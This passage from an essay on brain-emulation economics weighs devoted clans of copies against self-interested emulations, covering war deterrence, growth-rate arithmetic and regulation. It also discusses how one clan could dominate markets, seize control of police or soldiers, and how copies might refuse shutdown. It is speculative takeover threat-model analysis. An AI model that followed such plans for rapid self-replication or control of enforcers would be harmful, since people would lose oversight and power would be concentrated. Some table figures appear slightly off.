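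A simple model can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each doubling of a company's size raises every worker's output by 5 percent of what a lone worker produces, while coordination lowers it by 0.5 percent of that amount in a company of 1,000, a loss that grows in proportion to the company's size. The best size is then about 14,400 workers. If shared values removed half of the coordination loss, the best size would double to about 28,900, but output per worker would rise by only about 3 percent. If they removed nine tenths, the best size would grow tenfold and output per worker would rise by about 10 percent.

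Hanson expects something like the first case, since copies who agree on a goal still have to tell one another what they know. A clan could become a worldwide organization only if value differences accounted for nearly all the costs of size. Even then, it might struggle to correct its mistakes, because it would have no competitors whose success could reveal them. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues, following Gwern, that a company's internal plans need correction from an outside measure such as profit.

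### Where no court can enforce a contract

The best answer to Hanson is that his alternative needs an enforcer. Jensen and Meckling note that courts and police affect how much people rely on contracts, and therefore which forms of organization survive. No such enforcer exists between hostile countries, and inside a country the army and police are the enforcers. Shulman points to both cases and uses a war to illustrate the difference devotion could make.

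Suppose two powers have weapons that can completely destroy each other. If either strikes first, it wipes out its enemy, but the retaliation kills 90 percent of its own inhabitants. If one power consists of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90 percent chance of death, so victory would have to be worth more than ten times as much to them as peace. If the other is a superorganism, Shulman argues that its members would regard the loss as no worse than routine deletion and replacement, because they could rebuild their numbers as they gained new hardware from the spoils.

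A superorganism reduced to a tenth of its size could in principle grow back in about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if it doubles monthly. Its readiness to attack would also change peacetime bargaining, because it could make threats that a self-concerned enemy could not match. The enemy might have to give way, strike first, or give control of its own weapons to copies who do not mind dying.

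Several conditions have to hold before a clan can treat losing nine tenths of itself in a war as routine. If a third power of equal size stays out of the war, it will be ten times as large as the winner when the war ends, and the spoils will have to make up the difference. A devoted clan also cares about something besides its own numbers. If Ruth's clan wants a children's hospital, a war that destroys nine tenths of its cities will probably destroy the hospital too. Hanson similarly writes that emulations need not fear death but would fear war's destruction.

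The contrast also weakens if self-concerned emulations keep archives somewhere safe. An emulation that saves a copy of itself every five minutes and trusts the survivors to restart it may regard the attack as a short loss of memory. That trust depends on the government keeping its promises after a victory, which no outside court can guarantee. Governments also do not always act as their citizens would want, and leaders of self-concerned people have accepted enormous casualties before, usually while expecting to survive themselves.

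Shulman's other case, protecting improved emulations from piracy, depends on how well courts work. A contract can't be enforced against a pirate who takes copies to a country without effective courts, but a copy loyal to the clan might refuse to work for him if she realized what had happened. Devotion is therefore most valuable to governments and to clans whose assets thieves can easily carry abroad, and least valuable to a law firm in a well-governed city.

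### Other devoted clans

If devotion brought a large advantage, several clans would adopt it, and the winner among them would be the one with the most capable template, the best training methods or the cheapest hardware. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias argued that ability matters more as jobs get harder, because the gap between the best worker and the median worker grows without limit once a task is too hard for half the population. In the hardest jobs, a clan with a slightly better template could beat an equally devoted one by a wide margin.

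Different clans do not share values. Ruth's clan wants a hospital, and the clan of Omar, the auditor, might want a university. When they trade, each has to check the other's work and enforce a contract. A world of a thousand superorganisms would still need commercial law. It might need more than a world of selfish individuals, because nobody inside a clan would have a personal reason to expose its frauds.

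Shulman also expects competition to pressure clans into risky alterations when even a small gain in productivity lets one clan expand enormously and falling behind pushes it below subsistence. These alterations would make copies better workers but might drive them insane or change their values. Suppose an alteration raises growth from 1 doubling a month to 1.1 but has a 5 percent chance of replacing the hospital with some other goal. Ruth's clan might refuse it. If nine other clans accept, most of them will keep their goals and all of them will outgrow hers. Competition would then select for clans that are careless with their values. Their members' devotion would not protect those values, because every copy would follow whatever goal the altered template had.

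### How fast a small advantage adds up

Shulman expects that a modest advantage would let a lineage outbid the rest for hardware. How soon this would happen depends on how the lineage grows. If it starts with a share *s* of the market and doubles *d* more times a month than its rivals, it reaches half the market after log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*)/*d* months. A lineage that starts at 1 percent would take about 6.6/*d* months.

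| Doublings a month (rivals: 1.0) | Months from 1% to half the market | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66 | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 1.2 | 33 | 5.1% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 39% | 98% |
| 2.0 | 7 | 98% | Over 99.99% |

A lineage that grew 10 percent faster than its rivals, doubling 1.1 times a month, would still have only about 5 percent of the market after two years, the longest that Hanson expects the age of emulations to last. One that grew twice as fast as its rivals would take nearly the whole market in the first year. A 10 percent lead between good clans is realistic. Hanson once estimated on Overcoming Bias, from a ratio in present-day wealth, that the best emulation worker could take about six extra minutes of leisure in every hour, or 10 percent of its time.

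The table fits a clan that owns its hardware and grows by reinvesting what it earns. If the average server earns enough to double its owner's stock every month, an owner whose servers earn 10 percent more will double its stock about 1.1 times a month, ignoring wear. A clan that rents could grow much faster. Suppose each copy earns $1.10 an hour, hardware rents for $1 an hour, and the clan spends all its earnings on running more copies. Starting from one copy, the clan multiplies by 1.1 every hour and reaches a million copies in 145 hours, or about six days. Shulman's argument depends on this kind of growth.

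The six-day figure assumes that servers can be rented by the hour at a constant price and that clients switch as soon as a slightly better lawyer appears. A client in the middle of a lawsuit would be unwise to change lawyers for a 10 percent gain. Hanson also expects employers to create whole teams at once that almost never break up, so an outsider would often have to replace the entire team. As the clan grows, it raises the rent on servers and lowers the price of legal work, which reduces its margin on every further copy. Rivals can also hire Ruths or imitate her clan's methods, except for those that suit only her.

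Shulman's conclusion applies to self-concerned emulations who depend on wages. An emulation who owns a server could keep using it, giving up the rent that Ruth's clan would have paid. If the clan offered $1.10 an hour and the owner could earn $1 by working, staying alive would cost the owner a net 10 cents an hour, which most people would find cheap. Selection would therefore remove wage earners much faster than owners, and the outcome would depend on who held the hardware at the start.

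A real clan's growth rate would probably fall between the two calculated rates. An advantage of 20 percent, the rough figure for agency costs, could let a clan dominate within a two-year era in markets where it can rent hardware and work comes in small pieces, such as reviewing leases. That advantage probably would not be enough in work that depends on long relationships. If a clan were three times as productive as its rivals because its rivals refused to make spurs, it would win in both kinds of market.

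### What regulation could change

Laws already affect which management practices succeed. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared factories in Michigan and Indiana, which passed laws in 2012 limiting the power of unions, with factories in neighboring states. The laws led factories to tie pay, promotion and dismissal more closely to performance, and had little effect on other practices. Laws about emulations could similarly favor organizations held together by contracts or those held together by devotion. A country with good courts and secure servers would help firms of self-interested emulations and reduce a superorganism's advantage.

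The same difference in growth determines how far a country that banned superorganisms would fall behind the others. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and only one has a ban. If the one without a ban doubles 1.1 times a month and the other doubles once, the first will be 2.3 times as large as the second after a year. If it doubles twice a month instead, it will be 64 times as large after six months. The first gap might be tolerable, at least for a country with strong allies, but the second would let its rival disarm it.

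Some protections would cost little in either case. A law could let every spur retire at a millionth of human speed instead of being deleted, which would add only about 1 percent to hardware costs after a year. A right to keep running at full speed would be ruinously expensive. If a slot produces 1,000 spurs an hour and 4 percent of them refuse to end, the employer would need 40 more slots after the first hour.

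A different danger is that one clan's leaders could control everything. To prevent this, a government might let no clan supply more than a tenth of its police or soldiers. This would make a coup harder and reduce the chance that one deception fools the whole force, but different clans would have to work together under contract. Enforcing the limit requires knowing who is a copy of whom, and Hanson thinks that controlling the copying of emulations worldwide would take strong surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman adds that the police who enforced the rules might have to be superorganisms themselves, because their values would have to stay stable.

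If the same rules applied in every country, no country would fall behind by obeying them. Bostrom's essay *What is a Singleton?* lists problems that a single highest authority could solve, including arms races and the risk that one state gains a decisive advantage and uses it to harm everyone else. A treaty that covered only the largest powers might be enough if it lasted the whole era, but governments would have little time to negotiate it. If economies doubled every month, a year of negotiation would span twelve doublings. A country that kept superorganisms during that year, and grew even 10 percent faster than its neighbors, would be more than twice their size by the time they signed.
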